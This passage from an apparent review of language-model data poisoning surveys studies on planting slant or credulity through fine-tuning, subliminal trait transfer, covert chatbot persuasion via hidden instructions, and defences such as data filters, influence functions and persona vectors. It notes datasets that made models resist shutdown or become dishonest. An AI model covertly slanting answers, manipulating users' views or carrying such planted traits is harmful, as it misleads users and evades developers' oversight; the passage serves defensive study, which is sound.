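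The experiment counts against the idea that any regional association will produce the matching politics. But Graham and colleagues got a clear political split with about as many short answers about music. The music answers often gave reasons, such as a preference for "lyrics that aren't filthy", which reveal more about a person's values than a team name does. Graham and colleagues also checked their left and right labels against classifications by six models from different companies, which weren't shown the labels. The classifications matched in 92% of cases, including those for the options in the test without a judge. Terry didn't report a similar check, and many Southern states are also coastal, so the two sets of teams may not have suggested clearly different people.

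Together, the experiments suggest that a slant spreads to other topics when the examples clearly point to a wider outlook. None of the explanations can yet predict which topics will shift, or by how much, and Graham and colleagues describe the cause as an open question.

### Accepting false claims in a particular style

An attacker might want a model to be more credulous about claims presented in a certain way, for example as expert opinion. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) studied this in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. To build their dataset, FrameRef, they used a model to restate each of about 192,000 claims from fact-checking datasets in five styles: authoritative, consensus, emotional, sensationalist and prestige. In 2,400 human judgements, the style affected how often people accepted false claims but had no reliable effect on how often they accepted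 true ones.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to label claims as supported or refuted. They kept the correct labels but made some mistakes cheaper during training:

weight of an example in the loss = 0.3 for false claims in the chosen style, and 1 for all others

When De Lima and colleagues aimed the training at the authoritative style, the average probability of accepting a false claim in that style rose from 0.569 to 0.622. It rose by almost as much, or slightly more, in every other version of the claims, including the original wording. The same was true when the training targeted the consensus, prestige and sensationalist styles, while targeting the emotional style slightly reduced acceptance. The figures look more like a small general increase in credulity than an effect concentrated on the chosen style with partial spillover, which is how De Lima and colleagues describe it.

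In a control test, reducing the weight of the same number of false claims, chosen at random from all styles, raised acceptance by 0.109, about twice as much as the authoritative version did. The same method made Mistral-7B less likely to accept false claims. The task was also hard for these models. Llama's balanced accuracy was about 0.54 before and after the intervention, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

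Changing the loss requires control over training, so this attack needed more than access to the data. The researchers also tried relabelling false claims in one style as true, which requires access only to the data. The model then accepted far too many claims in general, and its performance fell so much that they abandoned the approach. This limited result suggests that it is hard to make a model too ready to believe claims in one style without affecting how it treats other styles.

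### Traits passed on through unrelated text

A reader could see some connection between the training data and the result in all the experiments on political slant, but not in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Clarke and colleagues' experiment with German lists of numbers relied on this effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cats".

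The trait can also appear when nobody asks about it. In an example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student model whose teacher had a preference for owls mentioned owls in answers to everyday questions.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out a mathematical explanation for a teacher and student that start from the same weights, θ₀. The instruction or training that gives the teacher its trait has the effect of moving it to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is the distance. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by δ. The squared distance between student and teacher then changes by:

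‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

The term δ · Δ is positive if the student's change points at least partly in the teacher's direction. For a small enough δ, the whole expression is then negative and the student has moved closer to the teacher. This can happen even if the numbers contain no reference to cats, because imitating small peculiarities in them can move the student's weights in that direction.

This reasoning depends on shared starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues found that the effect did not pass between models that began with independent weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in their starting weights, training text, size or architecture. Shared starting weights may make transfer easier, but they are not always necessary.

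The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (the rank limits how complex the added changes can be) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. After fine-tuning at one rank with Qwen's standard prompt, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that LoRA is not required. The results may differ because those experiments used models that had only been pre-trained, whereas Nief and colleagues used chat models.

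Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain the political shifts that Graham and colleagues found. To avoid transfer between copies of the same model, they trained GPT-4.1 on economics answers written by Claude. Transfer is sometimes possible between different models too, so stronger evidence comes from the think-tank experiment, in which the model still shifted after training on answers written by people.

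## Why readers do not notice slanted answers

Graham and colleagues found the slant in their fine-tuned models by scoring many answers and comparing them with the original model's. An ordinary user reads one answer to one question, so they have nothing to compare it with.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the town library from the earlier example and gets the favourable summary. Its facts are all correct, and the user has no second summary to compare it with. Nothing in the text shows that the three-week delay was left out. To notice the omission, the user would have to know about the delay already or think to ask whether the work finished on time.

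### Half of the arguments

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested whether people notice when information is missing. They asked 1,261 people in the United States to read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and then recommend whether it should merge with another school. The control group's article gave three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else's article gave the neutral point and only the three arguments for one side.

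People who had read only one side rated their information as adequate as the control group did. The difference was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 either way. They were also slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65). But roughly 88% of those who had read only the arguments for merging favoured it, compared with 23% of those who had read only the arguments against and about 55% of the control group.

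Half of the people given a one-sided article then read the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had expected first impressions to last, but enough people changed their minds to bring both groups close to the control group's rate. So people could use the other side's arguments once they had them, but they hadn't noticed that those arguments were missing.

No language model was involved, and nobody had a personal stake in the school. The articles also left out one side completely, and a summary can usually be slanted by omitting less.

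### Four accounts of two protests

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested framing in summaries written by a language model. The summaries covered the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The 1,912 participants, sampled to resemble the US population, read about both events in text from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o.

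GPT-4o wrote three versions of each summary, all factually accurate. For the default version, the researchers told it to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they used survey data to give it a set of political opinions. After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

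| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary:

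d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

All three differences were statistically significant but small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For the liberal version, the figure is about 58%.

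Readers of the liberal and conservative versions ended up 0.31 points apart, though GPT-4o wrote both about the same events. This gap is better evidence of the effect of framing than the comparison with Wikipedia, which is not a neutral baseline and whose summaries may differ from GPT-4o's in other ways.

Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal version moved liberal readers by 0.21 points, moderates by 0.18 and conservatives by 0.19. The conservative version moved conservative readers by 0.17 points in the conservative direction but had no significant effect on moderates or liberals. Shu, Karell and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have clashed with GPT-4o's liberal leaning and produced weaker text. Another possibility is that liberal readers resisted the conservative version.

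The default version had a significant effect in the whole sample but not within any of the three groups. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but an additional analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. This makes GPT-4o's unprompted framing changing opinions the least secure of the three findings. The article shows that accurate text can shift opinions, but it reports no measure of whether readers noticed the framing.

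### Suggestions that appear while people write

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues. Some of them used an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had instructed to favour one side. The researchers also asked people what they had noticed.

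In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests, which writers could accept with the tab key. One comparison group wrote without help, and another read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that people who used the assistant ended up closer to its position than those who wrote without help, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

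About 30% of the people who used the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and they shifted too. This suggests that seeing the suggestions was enough, although people who decline every suggestion may differ from other writers in other ways.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could track how each person changed. Participants who used the assistant again moved towards its position, while those without it did not move.

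Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them, even though the suggestions weren't subtle. When one participant began a sentence with "In my view", the assistant suggested a claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it breaches the US constitution. By the definitions used earlier, that is open advocacy rather than slant. People might find a selective but neutral-sounding suggestion even harder to fault, though the experiments didn't test this.

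The researchers also warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

The experiments weren't designed to show why attitudes changed. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. Each of these would help explain why the warnings failed, because by the end the biased argument is partly the writer's own. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shift may not last.

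### People who suspected a bias

Noticing a bias may not protect people from it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025), 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each played a mayor dividing leftover city funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They discussed their plan with a chatbot and then revised it. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, with a hidden instruction that made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

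Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the chatbot's side. On average, Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more.

Fisher and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the conversations. The chatbots did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, although the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.07). They differed clearly in framing, with the conservative chatbot emphasizing safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one emphasizing equality and vulnerable residents. Of these studies, this one has the most direct evidence that the slanted text worked through emphasis.

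When the researchers asked afterwards whether the chatbot had been biased, 54% of the people who had used a biased one said that it probably or definitely had. Even this figure may overstate how many noticed the bias, because the question invites suspicion and some people would presumably call a neutral chatbot biased. Without a rate for those false alarms, the 54% does not show how well people can tell a biased chatbot from a neutral one.

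People who recognised the bias were not significantly less influenced than those who didn't. But only 101 participants, across two parties and two kinds of chatbot, recognised it, and the researchers warn that they may have missed a real difference. Those participants may also have received more blatant answers, which could hide any benefit of noticing.

Knowledge of AI gave slightly more protection. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less influenced on topics that conservatives usually support. The budget task showed only two weak signs of a similar effect. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and they describe the result as a hypothesis to test, which seems right given how many comparisons they made.

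Readers also cannot reliably judge whether an answer is slanted by how helpful the conversation feels. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it and was free to lie. People rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more, when it had argued for the conspiracy. A correction afterwards reversed the effect, much as the missing arguments did in the school experiment. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, so a slanted but accurate account may persuade less than a lie.

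### Which warnings helped

Other researchers have had more success with warnings. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasize one side of an issue. The 3,208 American participants then discussed politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Naming the position the model would argue for made no detectable difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

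The wording of a bias warning seems to affect whether it makes a model less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct the economic misconceptions of 2,144 people. Some first read that the model might be biased despite its developers' efforts, which had no detectable effect. Others read that its training data favoured the party they opposed, which reduced persuasion by 23%, or by 28% with additional material about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive. These latter warnings made people less likely to accept corrections that economists consider true.

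A label that gives only a text's origin is even less effective. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment on over 1,500 Americans in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels.

Warnings worked in conversations but not for the writing assistant, possibly because people can argue with a chatbot. The strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment made people write more and push back more. Tomaino (2026) reports the opposite in *From People to Prompts*. In those studies, a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine.

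A writing assistant doesn't invite people to argue with it. They are composing a sentence when the suggestion appears, and may no longer be thinking about a warning they saw several minutes earlier. A summary of a news story or a batch of reviews doesn't invite argument either, so it is unclear whether the successful warnings would protect someone who only reads a slanted summary. A company that doesn't know its model is poisoned also can't name the slant, although it could still display the general warning.

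### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, researchers showed participants the slanted text. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot mainly for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search and other common features, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

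For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only where it seemed natural, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

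The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is only just distinguishable from zero. The open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also counted how many people supported a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

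On a five-point scale, users of the covert chatbot rated it 0.12 points more biased and 0.13 points more inclined to persuade than other users rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These are averages over about 2,000 people, and the two groups' ratings overlapped almost completely. If one user were picked at random from each group, the covert chatbot would get the higher bias rating about 53% of the time. A company could detect such a difference by surveying thousands of users, but one user's suspicion would be weak evidence of slant.

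These participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which probably made them more alert than ordinary users.

### Why the effects differ so much

Part of the gap between covert and open persuasion comes from opportunity. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and still 40% of the users never saw one. The average effect depends on how many people a message reaches:

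effect on everyone = share of people reached × effect on those reached

The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached. Adjusting for limited reach roughly doubles the effect, but the open conversation was still about five times as effective.

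The amount of argument probably explains some of the rest. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders came from quickly supplying more information. Coached experts could match a model limited to human speeds and message lengths. A passing remark in a conversation about a household budget contains little information. Velez and colleagues also found no larger effect among the people whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most openings for such remarks.

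Time also matters. Researchers asked for people's opinions straight after the open conversation, as in most of the other experiments, whereas someone might have read the covert argument weeks before the survey. The covert chatbot's effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 when the window was seven days. These people weren't a random selection, but the pattern suggests that the effect fades.

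The most useful comparison is a smaller experiment on the same service. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to present social media favourably or to weigh its pros and cons.

| Slanted material | Comparison | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Brief remarks on basic income over eight weeks | Unmodified chatbot | 0.034 |
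| The same, among people who received them | Unmodified chatbot | 0.068 |
| Default GPT-4o summaries of history | Wikipedia | 0.14 |
| Favourable conversation about social media | Balanced conversation | 0.168 |
| The same, three weeks later | Balanced conversation | 0.101 |
| Liberal GPT-4o summaries of history | Wikipedia | 0.28 |
| One open argument about basic income | Conversation about autumn | 0.36 |

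The rows cover different issues and questions, so small differences between them mean little. But the effects are larger wherever the slanted material was about the subject the person was already reading about or discussing. On this reading, the field experiment is consistent with the others. It shows that a chatbot has difficulty working an argument into unrelated conversations, while the summaries and the social media experiment show the effect a slant can have when it is part of the answer to the question.

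A slant planted through poisoned data could be tied to a topic or to a common task. A slant tied to a topic appears when a user asks about that topic, so the chatbot does not have to bring it up. But people may rarely ask. On the service that Velez and colleagues built, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and economic problems in 1.8%. A slant on abortion would therefore have appeared in at most 4 out of 10,000 conversations. A slant tied to a common task, such as summarising news, would reach many more people.

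### Instructed models and poisoned models

The researchers created the deliberate slant by instructing the model in the experiments on history summaries, writing assistants, partisan chatbots and covert argument. As far as their published descriptions show, none used poisoned training data. Fisher and colleagues explain that using an instruction meant they did not have to assemble a large training set.

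People would respond to the same summary in the same way whether the model that wrote it had been poisoned or instructed to slant it. This suggests that accurate but slanted text from a poisoned model could shift opinions a little, and that many people would consider it balanced. The default GPT-4o summaries offer some further support, because their liberal leaning came from training rather than from an instruction. However, it came from GPT-4o's training as a whole, not from a few planted examples.

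The experiments do not show that poisoned models write slanted text of the same quality. Yan and colleagues' poisoned model wrote worse answers about Joe Biden than the original did, and users might notice the drop in quality even if they missed the slant. A poisoned model also does not show its slant every time. Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's users ask about the poisoned topic, 45% of the answers carry the slant, and each slanted answer moves its reader by 0.17 standard deviations. The average shift among all users would then be 0.10 × 0.45 × 0.17, or about 0.008 standard deviations.

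A simple planted slant also differs from these experiments because it pushes every user the same way, including those who already agree and whose views can't shift much further. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against whatever each person believed, and Orchinik and Rand did the same with nearly everyone who held a clear view. The effect of a planted slant on a divided public could resemble that of the conservative history summaries, which mainly made conservative readers more conservative.

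## Checking the training data before use

Someone who reads a single slanted answer is unlikely to notice the slant. The developer has a better chance, because the training set contains every poisoned example and the developer can inspect the set before fine-tuning. But most standard checks score one example at a time and are designed to find text that is garbled, hostile or openly biased.

### Standard filters

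Chaudhari and colleagues tried several of these checks on the training answers that advertised Gibble, a company they invented. They did not try the checks on the poems with American settings or the reviews with meat dishes, so their results apply directly only to advertising.

One check used perplexity, which comes from the average loss per token. For an answer of n tokens:

perplexity = e^(loss / n)

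A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Filters remove examples with high perplexity because garbled text and meaningless trigger strings are hard to predict. The poisoned answers averaged 7.8 and the clean ones 14.1, so such a filter would mostly remove clean data. A language model wrote the poisoned answers, and text written by one language model tends to be predictable to another. The tasks may also explain part of the gap, since the poisoned answers all summarized product reviews, while the clean ones came from many tasks. A developer could flag unusually predictable text instead, but this would also flag honest answers written with a language model.

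A classifier for hateful language rated none of the answers as toxic, whether poisoned or clean. A sentiment measure rated 61.4% of the clean answers as negative and 3.1% as positive, compared with 32.9% and 19.0% of the poisoned ones. A filter for one-sided sentiment would therefore have removed a larger share of the clean answers than of the poisoned ones. Many of the reviews were presumably complaints, and a cheerful suggestion to shop at Gibble makes the summary of a complaint less negative. Anyone with both versions of the answers would see from the gap that something had changed, but a developer receives only one version.

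Chaudhari and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen2-32B, rate training examples for bias from 1 to 10. They told it to look for bias in general, because a real developer would not know which bias to look for. The advertisements got low scores, distributed indistinguishably from those of clean examples from five other tasks. The researchers assumed a careful attacker who had anticipated such a judge, so cruder examples might stand out more. A political slant might also score higher than an advertisement, because politics is closer to what people usually mean by bias. But the judge failed to flag a sales pitch that named a company, which is much more conspicuous than a Texan setting in a children's poem.

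All the datasets that Graham and colleagues built passed OpenAI's moderation screen, including one with deliberately false claims about food safety. After training on that set, GPT-4.1's score for pushing back against users with dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.10. Moderation screens target content such as hate and incitement, and an answer can be wrong or one-sided without containing any. The researchers had also read the answers to check that they stayed on topic and that their claims were defensible, except in the false set, where they checked only for topic. The right-leaning economics answers passed this check because their claims were defensible.

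### Patterns across examples

A slant is a consistent lean across many examples, so no single example shows it. A reviewer who rejected every library summary that leads with the delay would also reject many honest ones.

Even experts who can look at a whole dataset often fail to predict what a model will learn from it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this with datasets of about 150 examples that look fairly ordinary but change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. For each dataset, machine-learning researchers chose the behaviour they expected from a list of eight, which included acting distressed and resisting shutdown. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Most datasets caused more than one of the behaviours, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A language model,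 GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86% of trials.

These figures overstate how well both the experts and the model did. About 67% of the datasets made a model more likely to resist shutdown, so anyone who gave that answer every time would have outscored the experts. If only the behaviour each dataset was designed to cause counts as correct, the experts were right 21% of the time and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The experts spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and usually looked at only ten examples. The datasets came from a search for surprising effects, so an average one would be easier to judge, but a poisoned one could be harder because most of its examples are clean.

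The same thing happens by accident in commercial training. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset for business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after release.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how models learn habits that their developers didn't intend. Developers combine many sets of examples, each meant to teach one behaviour, but each set also contains accidental patterns. If the requests in a coding set use unusually formal language, the model may learn to answer formal requests with code. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Murray and colleagues found similar misplaced habits in models from several companies. Since developers miss accidental patterns in their own data, they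 could easily miss a deliberate one.

### Why most alarms are false

Rarity makes filtering harder still. Suppose a filter flags a share t of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones. If p is the poisoning rate, then:

share of flagged examples that are poisoned = t · p / (t · p + f · (1 − p))

If 25 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a filter that catches 60% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones would flag 15 poisoned examples and about 499 clean ones. Only about 3% of the 514 flagged examples would be poisoned. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need about 17 hours to read them all, and might well approve the 15 poisoned ones because each is defensible.

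The developer could instead delete all 514 without reading them. This loses only 5% of the clean data, which may be acceptable, but it leaves 10 poisoned examples. In PoisonForge, 10 were enough to plant words in poems, although the training sets there had only 1,000 clean examples.

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.15% for half of the flagged examples to be poisoned. A filter for bias in general is unlikely to be that precise.

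### Rules for each task

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that developers set rules for what an answer to each kind of request may contain. For example, a summary of a product review should not recommend other products, and a computer program should use only approved libraries. A language model checks each training example against the rules for its task, and a person reads any example that breaks them. The developer has to decide what a good answer looks like but does not have to guess what an attacker wants.

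Such a rule would flag the advertisements for Gibble and, if worded slightly differently, the meat dishes. Poems are harder to check because a rule against places that the title does not mention would flag many good poems, and the developer would again have to sort through false alarms.

Rules can also catch omissions if they state what an answer must include. A rule for summaries of building work could require both the planned and the actual duration, which would have caught the favourable account of the library. This works for routine tasks whose important facts are known in advance, but less well for an essay on abortion. Chaudhari and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and they expect determined attackers to get past some rules.

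### Comparing contributors and keeping records

A developer can also look for patterns by comparing one contributor's examples with everyone else's. If 30% of all summaries of building work lead with a delay, then about 7 or 8 of a contributor's 25 such summaries should do so by chance. The probability that 20 or more do is about one in three million. A developer who compared 1,000 contributors on 100 features each would expect a coincidence this unlikely in only about one of every 30 such surveys.

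An unusual count is a reason to read a writer's work closely, but it doesn't prove sabotage, because honest writers have habits too. Comparing writers is less reliable if an attacker controls several accounts, and impossible if one author wrote the whole set.

Someone also has to choose which features to count. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) automates this step for preference data, using a sparse autoencoder to find which of a model's internal features differ significantly between the preferred and rejected answers. This gives a list of concepts the model might learn, which a person can read before training starts. For Dolci, a public preference dataset, the method pointed to weaker safeguards, and a model trained on the data did become easier to trick into harmful answers. A developer could compare contributors in the same way, though Bhalla and colleagues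 did not.

These comparisons all require the developer to know where each example came from. A useful record would name the supplier, the individual contributor, any language model that helped write the answer, and anyone who edited it later. If a problem emerges after training, the developer can remove everything from the source responsible and train again. However, the records do not show whether a contributor is honest, and downloaded datasets often have no such records.

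Draganov and colleagues found that filtering the training data can fail even when the defender knows the target. They recommend checking the data's provenance, the dataset as a whole, and the trained model.

### Tracing an answer back to its examples

If a test model gives a suspicious answer, the developer can try to find the training examples responsible. The most direct way would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, but this would take 10,000 training runs for a set of 10,000 examples. Influence functions estimate the result from a single run. For a training example z and a measure of behaviour B:

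influence of z on B = −(∇B)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the training loss on the example, and ∇L(z) measures how that loss changes as each weight changes. ∇B measures how the behaviour changes with each weight. H measures how sharply the total loss curves in each direction, and including its inverse allows larger changes to weights that the rest of the data barely constrains. An example has a large influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that strongly affects the behaviour.

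Influence functions trace a model's behaviour to training examples. The behaviour is usually defined as the probability of one particular answer, which makes a slant hard to trace because the answer also contains other content. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a badly behaved model about revenge, and its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Influence functions linked the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the researchers replaced the answer's probability with a direction inside the model that represented an "evil" character, the top examples concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. A search based on one slanted summary of a library might similarly return examples about libraries rather than the ones that taught the slant.

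Researchers also have broader doubts about influence functions. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that the examples influence functions select are relevant on average but do not always have the property in question. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that influence scores can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing examples or changing their weight in training. Researchers often test tracing methods by planting known examples and checking how highly the method ranks them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) uses this test for harmful data, hidden triggers and false knowledge, which are all easier to recognise than a slant.

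TURF, a tool by Murray and colleagues, starts from an odd answer and searches the training data for a feature of the request that usually occurs with that behaviour. They tested it on Tülu 3, whose developers have published all its training data, and traced many of the model's odd habits to simple causes, such as a correlation that nobody had noticed. Removing or rebalancing the data responsible weakened the habits. Searching for shared features suits a slant better than searching for single examples, because a slant can come from a pattern across many defensible examples. But like every tracing method, TURF only works once someone has noticed a suspicious answer.

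### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Some researchers try to predict a dataset's effect without training on it. In *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper, Runjin Chen and others proposed measuring how far each training answer would pull the model towards a certain trait. They first find a direction in the model's internal activity, v, that corresponds to the trait, such as sycophancy. For a request x with training answer y, they have the model write its own answer, y′, and calculate:

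score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a is the model's internal activity as it processes the request and the answer. A high score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer. The subtraction matters because the model learns little from an answer that resembles what it already writes. The developer can then remove high-scoring examples or inspect the source of a high-scoring batch.

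Kowal and colleagues compared this score with influence functions on datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as wrong medical advice. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with this score, 57 seconds with a simpler version that omits the model's own answer, and 1,161 seconds with influence functions. Both versions of the score did well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being tested, but were less reliable when the two were very different, as when mistakes in school mathematics made a model more "evil". In such cases, the simpler version sometimes failed completely.

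The simplest version did best on a set of real conversations. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 5% of examples that this version rated safest. The model followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and it scored 0.8 for harmfulness on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 2.3 for the other model. Both scores are very low, so the practical gain was small. They also suggest that filtering groups of related examples may be more robust than filtering single ones.

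A developer who screens training data for unwanted traits must choose those traits in advance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a screen for eight traits, including sycophancy and callousness, and notes that it cannot flag a dataset whose problem nobody anticipated. A developer could also screen for left- and right-leaning politics, but is unlikely to think of screening for poems set in Texas.

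Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use the dataset itself instead of a list of traits. They run the examples through the untrained model and average its internal activity, h. They then add this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activity as it answers test questions:

new activity = a + α · h

The changed answers predict what fine-tuning would do. The method used about 20% as much computing time as fine-tuning. The researchers tested it on datasets that look harmless but shift a model's preferences, which a keyword search and a GPT-4o judge both failed to detect. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

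| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The prediction for Reagan had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the prediction for New York had the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also report the best result over a range of strengths, but a developer who did not yet know the outcome could not choose the strength that way.

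All the examples in these datasets carried the bias, which makes prediction much easier. In a mixed set, the average is:

h = (1 − p) · h_clean + p · h_poison

With 25 poisoned examples in 10,000, the poison moves the average by only 0.25% of the distance between h_clean and h_poison. The method would therefore be more useful if applied separately to each supplier's or contributor's examples. Even then, it depends on test questions that would bring out the slant.

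### Training choices that weaken poison

A developer who cannot find the poisoned examples may still be able to reduce their effect. In PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues usually computed the loss only on the answers. When they also included the instructions, the average attack success rate across three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%.

| Model | Loss on answers only | Loss on whole text |
|---|---|---|
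| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% |

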